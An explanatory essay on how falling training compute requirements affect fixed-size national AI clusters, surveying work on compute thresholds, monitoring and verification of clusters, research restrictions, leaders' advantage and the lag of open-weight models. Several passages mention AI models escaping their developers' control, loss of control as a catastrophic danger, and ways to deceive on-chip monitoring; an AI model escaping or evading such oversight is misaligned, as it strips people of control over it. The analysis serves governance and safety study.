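# Falling training compute requirements and the danger of fixed-size national AI clusters

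## Training compute, efficiency gains and clusters of fixed size

A developer trains an AI model by feeding data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, a little at a time to improve its outputs. This takes a huge number of arithmetic operations, nearly all of them multiplications and additions. Training compute is the total number of these operations, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs probably use more than 10^26 FLOP, and that the compute used in the most compute-intensive runs is growing about fivefold a year.

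Better algorithms and data also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so a model that strains the largest company's data centre one year may take only a fraction of the operations to train a few years later. This matters for governments that own, fund or control a cluster, which is a set of AI chips linked so that they can work on a single training run. Even if a national cluster never grows, it can train a more capable model each year with the same number of operations.

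### Why more compute has gone with more capability

Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four to work out how the parameters should change. Using more compute therefore means training a bigger model, training on more data, or both.

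Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between these quantities and a model's error. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from this one:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. E is the loss that would remain however much compute was used, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to data. The last two terms shrink slowly as N and D grow. Each further proportional cut in the error requires multiplying compute again, so researchers usually plot compute on a logarithmic axis.

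*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes a model's performance, measured by a hard metric such as loss, from its capabilities, which are the things it can do in the world. Performance improves smoothly, while capabilities may arrive abruptly. Benchmark scores also rise with compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. With developer and release period held constant, ten times more compute was associated with about 2.2 times the odds of a correct answer, enough to raise a model's score from 50% to roughly 69%. But compute accounted for only about a third of the variation across the whole set. Differences between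 developers, and between models from the same developer, accounted for most of the rest.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the best, rather than average, performance that models reach with a given amount of compute. They used about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026. On four of six benchmarks, an upper boundary fitted to older models still described newer ones closely. On mathematical reasoning, the boundary kept rising, so newer models could score higher with the same compute. Better methods therefore seem to have helped some skills more than others.

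Training compute is also a poor guide to a model's performance on any one task. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's research service, notes that compute is better at predicting average performance over many tasks, and that further training with fairly little compute can greatly improve a particular skill such as reasoning. They see a large initial training run as a foundation without which the later techniques can achieve little. That seems about right, though how large the initial run must be is changing.

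### What a cluster can spend on one run

The most compute that a cluster can put into one model is a product of four numbers:

cluster budget = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds

Peak FLOP per second is the speed on the chip's data sheet. It depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, reaches close to 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, and halving the bits typically doubles the speed. Utilization is the share of that peak that the training run achieves. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60% for language models. Utilization is this low because parts of a chip spend much of their time idle until data arrives or an earlier calculation finishes. The largest training runs usually last two to four months, and few people expect them to exceed a year.

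So the compute budget of a fixed-size cluster can still grow. Engineers might triple it by raising utilization from 20% to 60%. They might also switch to a lower-precision format, if the chips support one and training stays stable, or let the run go on for longer. Each of these gains has a limit, however, and a team that has reached it cannot get the same gain again the following year. The formula also holds only if the whole cluster works on one model. Most publicly funded clusters have other users, whose work reduces the compute available for training that model.

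### The efficiency gain and effective compute

Capability can be plotted against training compute, with compute on the horizontal axis. The curve for a given year's methods rises to the right. A better method moves the curve to the left, because every level of capability now takes less compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines the efficiency gain as the factor by which the curve has moved. If a capability took 10^24 FLOP under the old method and takes 10^23 under the new one, the gain is 10.

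The same shift has a second reading. Hold compute constant and look upward: the new curve lies above the old one, so the same operations reach a higher capability. To reach it with the old method, a developer would have needed ten times the compute. Hence the term effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain × actual training compute

A cluster whose hardware stands still can therefore have a growing supply of effective compute, always relative to the methods of some base year.

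Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did much to establish this way of counting. They trained a series of image classifiers designed after AlexNet (2012) and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and each pass took half as many operations.

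People usually call this algorithmic progress, but the name is a little misleading because better data and distillation also contribute. Epoch AI suspects that better data explains most of the recent gains. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT was an early example, and it kept 97% of the ability of its larger teacher for about 3% of the compute. Like most such figures, that 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, but this hardly matters to a government that can get a teacher someone else has trained.

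### Cheaper hardware does not help a cluster already built

The dollar cost of training a model to a given standard has also fallen, and faster than the number of operations required. Pilz and colleagues separate the causes with two functions. Hardware price performance, b = f_h(i), gives the compute budget b, in operations, that an investment of i dollars buys. Algorithmic efficiency, p = f_a(b), gives the performance p achieved with that budget. Combining them gives p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions improve over time. For hardware, the number of operations per second that a dollar buys doubled roughly every two years between 2006 and 2021.

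Someone who is about to buy chips gains from both. For the owner of an existing cluster the first conversion is over, since the money has already turned into particular chips with a particular speed, and they do not run faster because next year's chips are cheaper. Only f_a still improves. (Cheaper hardware does still help everyone who keeps buying, which matters when the question is who leads.)

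Dollar figures are therefore a bad basis for judging what a fixed cluster can do. Hernandez and Brown cite a public contest to train an image classifier to a set accuracy, in which the cost fell by a factor of 184 in less than a year, while the operations needed for the same accuracy had fallen only tenfold over about four years. The drop in cost combines the effects of better algorithms, faster chips, lower cloud prices and fuller use of each chip. A finished cluster can benefit from better algorithms and, up to a point, from fuller use of its chips, but not from faster chips or lower cloud prices.

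### When a fixed cluster reaches a past capability

If the compute needed for some capability falls by the same factor each year, then

C(t) = C0 / g^t

Here C0 is the compute needed at the start, g is the yearly efficiency gain, and C(t) is the compute needed after t years. Ho and colleagues model the decline in this exponential form and express it as a halving time, which is ln 2 / ln g in years. Their central estimate of about eight months corresponds to a g of nearly 3.

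The cluster can train a model with that capability once C(t) has fallen to the cluster budget. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the crossing time:

t = ln(C0 / cluster budget) / ln g

Because the numerator is a logarithm, doubling the size of the cluster brings the crossing forward by exactly one halving time, whatever the cluster's initial size. When requirements fall quickly, a government gains as much by waiting a few months as by doubling its number of chips. The wait depends heavily on g, since doubling ln g halves it.

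The formula assumes that g is constant over time and that the team running the cluster has the methods that produced g. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz similarly assume that everyone has equal access to improvements, though they acknowledge that leading companies may keep some to themselves. Efficiency can differ widely between developers. Among smaller models, Mertens and colleagues found that some developers got up to 61 times more out of each operation than others.

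The assumption most likely to fail is that g is the same at every scale, which would make the old and new curves on the graph parallel. Some changes in method are scale-dependent improvements, whose efficiency gain grows with the amount of training compute. They make the curve steeper, and a developer with little compute benefits little from them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. If compute is fixed at T, capability cannot exceed T^2, however good the algorithms become, so a cluster of fixed size would never reach a capability above that limit. Ho and colleagues warn that their trend is not compelling evidence that anyone can train extremely small models to match much larger ones.

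### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Researchers use the term "algorithmic progress" for two different rates, and g should be the first of them, catch-up progress. Catch-up progress is how fast the minimum compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Researchers can measure it directly from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Frontier progress is how fast better methods raise the highest capability anyone can reach, for a given path of compute growth. Measuring it requires estimating how much compute older methods would have needed to reach capabilities they never reached. Hernandez and Brown suggest that an older game-playing system, if scaled up, might have needed a thousand or more times as much compute to play Go as well as AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players. Records of actual training runs don't show that gain, because nobody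 trained the older system at that scale.

The two rates can differ considerably. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the top models' performance to compute, leaving a modest share for better methods. They also found that, among the major developers in their data, the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score well below the top had fallen about 50-fold.

The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a government that wants to know when its cluster could match a model that was the world's best two years ago. The capability already exists, so C0 is a real quantity that outsiders can at least estimate. Stronger models can supply training data or serve as teachers for distillation, and everyone knows the goal is reachable. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but the leader has no stronger model to learn from, so the catch-up rate does not apply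 at the frontier. The crossing time also does not show when a fixed cluster would match the leaders of the day, who will have advanced in the meantime.

### The question and three answers

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, set in a law or agreement, above which a developer has extra duties or may not train at all. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets one at 10^25 FLOP. Regulators can apply a threshold before a model exists because developers can estimate training compute in advance. But as compute requirements fall, models trained with the same amount of compute become more capable.

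There are three views on whether a national cluster that never grows becomes a serious danger, which bears on whether lawmakers should change thresholds. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that if efficiency keeps improving, small unmonitored clusters will eventually be able to train catastrophically dangerous models. Pilz and colleagues stress that the same gains let the largest investors train more capable models, so those investors stay ahead and will most likely encounter each new danger first. The third view, supported mainly by evidence from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), is that much of the measured gain comes from a few changes that help mainly at large scale, so a small team with fixed hardware benefits far less.

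## The case that a cluster of fixed size grows steadily more dangerous

The fullest version of this argument comes from Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley. MIRI's governance researchers want an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they one day decided they had to. He writes about any cluster that might slip out of control, not national clusters in particular, but his reasoning applies quite directly to a government that builds a cluster and never enlarges it.

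### What the argument assumes

The case for restraint requires that some level of AI capability be catastrophic. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, name four dangers: loss of control over powerful systems, misuse by malicious actors, war between great powers and authoritarian lock-in. In the later paper, Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause catastrophic harm directly or substantially help to develop a model that could. He also includes any model that someone could modify to do either. This definition is broad enough to include a model that is harmless in itself but good at AI research, so a cluster reaches the dangerous level sooner than it would if only directly destructive systems counted.

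The argument also assumes that the compute needed to reach that level keeps falling. Barnett cites estimates of the decline from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example at the slow end of that range, in which a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, argues that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the world's total. A cluster that has become tiny next to the newest data centres can still train everything it could train before, and more as compute requirements fall. This assumes the cluster stays the same size, but the commentary notes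 that AI chips typically last only a few years, so the owner would have to replace those that fail. Losing half the chips, however, would delay the point at which the cluster could train a dangerous model by only about eight months, at the usual estimate of how fast requirements fall. Gradual chip failure therefore doesn't remove the danger unless the owner lets the whole cluster die.

Finally, nobody can reliably recall a trained model. The largest open models take up around one terabyte, which is small enough for anyone to copy. Training leaves many copies on different chips, along with saved checkpoints. A developer with physical access to the hardware might also extract the model through side channels, such as traces in a chip's power use. Even a government that deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

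### Two problems with the same cause

Suppose that governments have agreed to ban training above a certain number of FLOP, and that inspectors watch every large cluster. As training becomes more efficient, a catastrophically dangerous model may come to need less compute than the threshold allows. A developer could then train it legally while the inspectors watched. Most national clusters would have this problem, because their owners announce them and their locations are known. Lowering the threshold would fix it, and although that may be hard to negotiate, inspectors would already be in place.

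Barnett's other problem is clusters without inspectors. Once a small, unmonitored cluster can train a dangerous model, lowering the compute threshold does nothing by itself, because nobody is there to enforce it. The authorities must find and watch smaller clusters, and if compute requirements fall threefold a year, so does the size of cluster they must watch. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Even a large military cluster could go uninspected if it were secret, since a state may refuse to let inspectors in.

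As a limiting case, Barnett imagines that a single consumer GPU, the kind of chip in a gaming computer, is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He offers this as an illustration, not a forecast. Governance based on compute would then probably be infeasible. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and consider such monitoring morally undesirable in any case. If a model needs 10,000 GPUs today and the requirement falls threefold a year, it would take about eight and a half years to reach one GPU with the same training time, and somewhat longer to reach one consumer GPU, which is slower. At 60-fold a year, it would take a little over two years. Nobody has shown that either rate would hold for that long, but problems would start well before one GPU was enough.

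He also rates how easily governments could undo each development that weakens their control. If someone finds a way to deceive the monitoring equipment on chips, governments can repair the damage. Chips that have spread to unknown places are difficult to recover. Continued algorithmic progress gets his worst rating, "almost impossible" to reverse. Barnett doesn't say why, but a training method is knowledge, and once it has been published, governments can't seize it as they could a chip.

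### Why training is easier to restrain than use

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of only a few can run it. Much of Barnett's strategy depends on this gap. The authorities need to watch sites with thousands of chips to prevent the training of dangerous models, but they would have to watch every cluster of a few chips to prevent the use of one that already exists. Scher and Thiergart point out that small models already run on a laptop.

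Scher and colleagues consider it much easier for inspectors to tell whether someone is training a new model than to confirm that an existing one is not doing something dangerous. With the methods of 2025, training required chips to exchange data much faster than running a model did, so slow cables between chips could prevent training while still allowing models to run.

As soon as a national cluster can train a dangerous model, it can also run many copies of it. If one copy takes eight GPUs, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs can run 1,250 at once. If the model is good at AI research, those copies could look for better training methods, and the compute requirement would fall faster. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. Less than a year later, Barnett listed AI companies' race to automate AI research among the trends that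 could end governments' ability to intervene.

The gap depends on current methods, as Barnett acknowledges. Models that reason for longer before answering use more compute per answer. If the most dangerous uses needed an enormous amount of compute, only large clusters could support them, and inspectors would already be watching those.

### From limits on compute to limits on research

Scher and colleagues conclude, with visible reluctance, that a lasting halt has to cover research as well, because better methods weaken any limit on compute. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

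A single invention can cut the compute requirement sharply, and is harder to predict than steady improvement. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the requirement 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A new paradigm outside deep learning might need so little hardware that a treaty based on counting chips would be useless against it.

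The draft treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on methods for training a model across many scattered sites, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Researchers could still apply AI to particular tasks such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery. An international body would sort the restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work they must forbid. No country could fund, host, teach or publish forbidden research. To check compliance, the United States and China would interview researchers and place auditors in certain organizations, and member states would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues count on the field being small. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred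 are critical to frontier development.

General research looks hard to separate from applied research. A method that speeds up training for a model that reads X-rays will often do the same for a general model, and the draft leaves such cases to the international body.

### Could a shortage of compute slow the research by itself?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a cap on compute might slow algorithmic progress without banning any line of research. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used to pre-train two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments and worked out the speed of the hardware.

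The results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to avoid restricting research. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. So would a cap of eight H100s, half of what the draft treaty would let people own without monitoring. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, trained all its models on one machine with eight older chips. A quarter of the innovations took almost no operations to develop because they were more efficient ways to compute exactly the same result, though testing some of them at scale briefly took a lot of hardware.

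However, among the innovations that did use substantial compute, the number of operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continued to 2028, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might slow progress. The study also leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything companies have kept secret, so the innovations took more compute than it counts. But researchers with little compute would learn to use it more carefully. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically and that governments would have to combine them with legal measures.

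Economic models are less conclusive. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that investment in compute also produces better algorithms, so slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily developers can substitute research labour for research compute, and the result depends on the model. The two are strong substitutes in the baseline version, but extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra compute in a version that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, leading companies spend a large part of their compute on experiments, but that doesn't show how much they would lose with less compute. Barnett's 36 cases suggest that many useful ideas can start small, but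 it is unclear how many would have spread without a large test later.

As long as others publish their methods, the owner of a fixed-size cluster can benefit from their experiments and save its own compute for training. If a treaty stopped everyone else's research, a government that wanted to cheat would have to find efficiency improvements itself, and each experiment would use compute it needed for the final training run.

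### Objections from feasibility and freedom

Barnett raises several of the practical difficulties himself. Researchers can move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres will probably keep them out of its classified research too, and its rivals will suspect a secret programme whether or not one exists. And if AI systems can do the research, watching human researchers achieves much less. His main answer is that few people can advance the frontier, so a government could hardly recruit them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. This is persuasive for a large programme but less so for a small one, and Scher and colleagues concede that work on an alternative to deep learning might involve only a few researchers with ordinary hardware.

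Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, supports restraint but doubts that it could last. He works at the AI company Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity. If the compute requirement halves every eight months, a rogue developer with 10% of a paused leader's compute catches up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects slower progress during a pause, because fewer people would be working on it and they would have less compute for experiments. He thinks a determined government could enforce a research ban at home fairly well, but that it would be much harder to make sure a rival isn't running a secret research effort. He finds the surveillance that high confidence would require "extremely scary". He thinks a large coalition could prevent potentially world-ending AI for at least a few years, partly by tightening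 its compute limits as algorithms improve, but doubts that it could do so for decades.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about a scenario in which the United States and China manage AI jointly, accepts the premise that academic-grade hardware may one day be enough to train a dangerous AI. It also accepts that no agreement between countries that distrust each other could then hold, because anyone might be hiding a few supercomputers. But it argues that stopping algorithmic progress entirely could take authoritarian-seeming measures, so governments should instead slow it where they can do so easily and use the time, a decade or two, to make AI safe. This seems reasonable if the safety work succeeds in time, but MIRI's researchers doubt that anyone can count on that.

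Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but point to precedents for it. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen produces it. Biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 voluntarily gave up some dangerous experiments with DNA. Neither precedent fits very well. Thousands of people in many countries already know how to train large models, and American courts have never settled whether the nuclear secrecy rule is constitutional, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it.

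They also reply that unrestricted development threatens freedom more, since it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This comparison will sway readers who expect superintelligence soon, but those who think it is distant or impossible would see a certain loss of liberty weighed against a speculative one.

Barnett's own proposals for the present are much milder. He asks governments to track AI chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, develop monitoring technology, follow AI capabilities closely and pursue diplomacy. These measures would preserve the option of restraint with relatively little sacrifice. But none of them slows algorithmic progress, which he considers almost impossible to reverse. Even if a government adopted all five and could still count chips, the number needed to train a dangerous model would keep falling.

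### Does the danger grow steadily?

The argument requires only that the cluster eventually becomes able to train a catastrophic model, not that danger builds up gradually. Until that point, the cluster trains better models each year, but none of them is catastrophic. A single invention like the transformer could bring that point forward by two years at once. If the improvements depend on large scale, the cluster may never reach it.

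An outsider's estimate of the risk should rise steadily, even though the cluster becomes able to train a dangerous model at a single moment. Barnett stresses that nobody knows in advance what a system will be able to do or how much compute a dangerous one would need, so there is no visible point of no return. Suppose that a cluster can spend 10^25 FLOP on a model and that a dangerous model would need somewhere between 10^26 and 10^30 today, with each order of magnitude equally likely. If the requirement falls threefold a year, it will come within the cluster's reach between about two and ten and a half years from now. During that period, each year adds around 12 percentage points to the chance that this has already happened. The numbers are invented, but the estimated risk would also climb year by year under any similarly broad uncertainty.

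The word "steadily" also suits a world with many clusters. At the same threefold rate, a cluster with a tenth of the compute would become able to train a given dangerous model about two years after the larger one, so the number of governments with that ability would rise gradually even if each gained it abruptly. The largest clusters would gain it first, which would give some warning to everyone except the owner of the largest. A run of harmless models from that cluster shows that it has not yet reached the danger threshold, but not whether it will do so in one year or ten, which is why Barnett wants governments to act before they have clear evidence.

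## The case that the largest developers keep their lead

Pilz and colleagues conclude, more hopefully, that because the owners of the largest clusters encounter each dangerous capability first, they have time to prepare everyone else for it.

### One improvement, two effects

When efficiency rises, the same model costs less to train, so more developers can afford to train it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same money also buys better performance. This is the performance effect, and it benefits the largest investors too.

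In one example, a model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level. At first nobody can train such a model. The first improvement in efficiency lets a large investor train one, a second lets a company with a moderate budget do so, and a third lets even an individual do so. By then the large investor's models are well beyond Capability X.

In a hypothetical example, three developers can use 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP on a training run. Capability X takes 10^27 FLOP today, and the requirement falls by a factor of three each year. The largest developer reaches X in about two years, the next in about four and the smallest in a little over six. By then, the largest can train a model that would take 10^29 FLOP with today's methods.

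Pilz and colleagues first assume in their model that each developer's investment stays constant, that all developers have equal access to improvements, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. They later relax all three assumptions. Investment has in fact grown, mostly among the leaders. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in compute in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Access to improvements is also unequal. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but released almost no such information about GPT-4, and some leading companies design their own chips. Higher investment and better access widen the leaders' lead, but small developers can narrow it by using models they didn't train, whether published or stolen.

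A national cluster of fixed size falls further behind as the leading developers add compute. Suppose a new cluster can match the leader's largest training run, training methods become three times as efficient each year for both, and the leader also increases its compute fivefold a year. The cluster would then need about two and a half years to match the model the leader has after one year, and almost ten years to match the one the leader has after four. Its lag would grow from one and a half years to nearly six. If the leader stopped adding hardware, the lag would stop growing but wouldn't shrink.

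A lead can also lose its value. Classifiers of handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from a better one. Once the leaders approach such a ceiling, further efficiency gains do little for them while smaller developers keep catching up. Rapidly diminishing returns can have nearly the same effect without a ceiling. In a contest, however, the leader can keep winning with a very small absolute advantage, as when a trading program gets the trade because it is slightly faster than its rivals.

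### What the lead is good for

Pilz and colleagues infer that governments can address the most severe risks, at least for a time, by overseeing a few large developers. Governments could require these companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities and share the results. The time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or careless developers can then be used to build defences. The leaders' own models can help, for instance by finding software flaws before weaker models do. Even near a performance ceiling, the leaders could run far more copies of their models than smaller developers could.

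This inference has some gaps, most of which they point out. A company may not notice what its model can do until after release. Some dangerous models may need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A leader that slows down for safety gives up part of its lead. If the danger is a model that escapes control, the leader may discover this when its own model escapes, and can hardly use that model for defence.

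### Will efficient developers buy fewer chips?

The leaders' advantage also depends on how much they continue to spend. After the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, many commentators predicted that AI companies would need fewer chips. Epoch AI argues that efficiency will probably raise spending instead. It doesn't rely on the Jevons paradox, often cited for this claim, which is the observation that using a resource more efficiently sometimes increases total consumption. The effect varies too much between markets. More efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly just saved money.

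The argument depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and other goods, which measures how strongly buyers shift towards AI when its relative price falls. If the relative price changes by a factor k and the elasticity is σ, spending on AI relative to everything else changes by a factor of k^(1−σ). If the relative price halves and the elasticity is 2, buyers buy four times as much AI relative to other goods, so relative spending doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5, relative spending falls by about 30%. Efficiency therefore raises AI's share of spending only if the elasticity is above one.

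Epoch AI notes that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while training became much more efficient. This disproves the idea that efficiency always reduces spending, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the rise. The longer history of computing is mixed. US spending on computing equipment grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then fell as a share of GDP even though computation kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suspects the market became saturated, since someone with a smartphone has little use for a second one.

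Epoch AI expects AI's usefulness to keep growing because AI may come to replace human labour, which receives about 60% of US GDP, compared with 0.6% for all computing hardware. If that happens, the largest developers have reason to keep buying chips, and their lead over a fixed-size cluster widens. If AI's usefulness levels off first, they may buy fewer.

### The argument that cheap and expensive models converge

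Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, assume that the leaders keep increasing their spending exponentially and still predict that their advantage will fade. By "meek" models they mean those trained on a small, constant budget. They start from a scaling law for loss:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective compute, and 1.7 is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. Halving the removable part takes nearly 90 times as much compute.

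Two developers each start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. Each year, better hardware multiplies what a dollar buys by 1.4, and better algorithms multiply the result by 2.8. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year. The leader also raises its investment about 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows about 14-fold. After t years, the difference in their losses is

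gap = 1070 × [(3.9^t × C0)^(−0.155) − (14^t × C0)^(−0.155)]

where C0 is the initial 10^20. At first the leader's loss falls faster and the gap opens. Later the leader has little removable loss left, while the meek developer still has plenty, so the gap closes. With these numbers it peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years and falls to about 0.09 after ten, when the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much. An older estimate of the exponent delays the peak to about ten years.

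The meek developer buys its compute at each year's prices, which the owner of a finished cluster cannot do. Without the hardware factor of 1.4, the owner's gap with the largest developers peaks after nearly four years and is about 40% higher than the meek developer's peak gap. After ten years, more than half of the owner's peak gap remains, compared with about 44% for the meek developer. In this model, a fixed-size cluster still converges with the largest developers, but more slowly.

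The evidence for convergence is thin, and most of it concerns the cost of running models rather than the compute used to train them. Gundlach and colleagues found that models that were cheap to run had been closing in on the best ones on MMLU-Pro. They had to use the number of parameters as a rough substitute for training compute, and by that measure the gap seemed constant or growing. They are also unsure whether their model applies to systems that learn from trial and error or from data they generate themselves. A system that only imitates human text approaches a limit, but these systems might go well past it. This uncertainty matters a lot because such training has driven much of the recent progress.

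### Where the two models disagree

Both models predict that a small developer will eventually reach any given level of performance, and both allow the leader's effective compute to pull further ahead. They differ on whether the extra compute remains useful. Pilz and colleagues treat convergence in performance as an exception that occurs near a ceiling or where returns diminish quickly. Gundlach and colleagues expect it generally, because the loss has a floor.

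*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a sequel that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson also co-wrote, shows that whether the gap closes depends on the measure used. If the measure has an upper limit, as a test score does, the gap always closes eventually. If it has no upper limit but grows smoothly enough, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, which itself grows extremely slowly.

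One of their examples is the length of task that a model can complete. If a task has n independent steps and the model fails each with a small probability ε, then the longest task it can complete with probability q is

n ≈ −ln(q) / ε

A model that fails 1% of steps has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, while one that fails 0.1% has the same chance on a task of about 690. The two score almost the same on a test of single steps, at 99% and 99.9%, yet the second can do tasks ten times as long. As the leader improves, its advantage in task length can keep growing while the gap in test scores shrinks towards zero.

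Chess shows the same split. A cheap phone can beat any human champion, so the gap closed long ago for someone who only wants to beat people, but it remains open for someone who wants to beat the best chess program. I would not call either measure right in general, so a government assessing a cluster has to ask which one the harm depends on.

### Is danger absolute or relative?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. Watching the largest training runs can help show how close AI is to human-level ability, but it is not enough to track AI that could help a novice attack the power grid, because that capability stays equally harmful as it takes less compute to develop. She compares this to a nuclear bomb needing less uranium each year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with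 a large enough plot of soil.

For this kind of harm, the leaders' head start protects people only if they use the time it gives them to prepare. Toner uses the term adaptation buffer for the period between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, when society can strengthen its defences. Many of these defences need no AI, such as training the operators of power and water systems or planning how to recover from an attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise urges governments to put more effort into adaptation alongside restrictions on AI itself. Toner would lengthen the buffer with modest delays to open releases and better forecasts, but she thinks trying to stop the spread indefinitely would be invasive and ineffective.

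Other harms, such as those in a war, depend on how a state's AI compares with its opponent's. Fogelson and colleagues mention the speed of a cyberattack and the ability to adapt to active defenders as advantages that may keep growing with compute. As a fixed-size cluster falls further behind the leaders, it threatens them less in such contests, though it may still threaten a neighbour with no cluster.

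The danger of losing control of a model seems to depend on its absolute capability. A model that can escape its developers is still dangerous even if a better one exists elsewhere, unless the better one can help contain it. Toner leaves this danger outside her argument because people have long experience of adapting to new weapons but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. She also doubts that adaptation would be enough if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years.

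### How long the buffer lasts

The best available measurement of the buffer comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on an index that combines many benchmarks. It then found the latest date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher than the model it was catching up to. Between 2023 and October 2025, the average lag was three months.

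Cyber skills matter more here than general ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, one of which required a 32-step attack. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it matched a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber lag of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months. In the newest measurement, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

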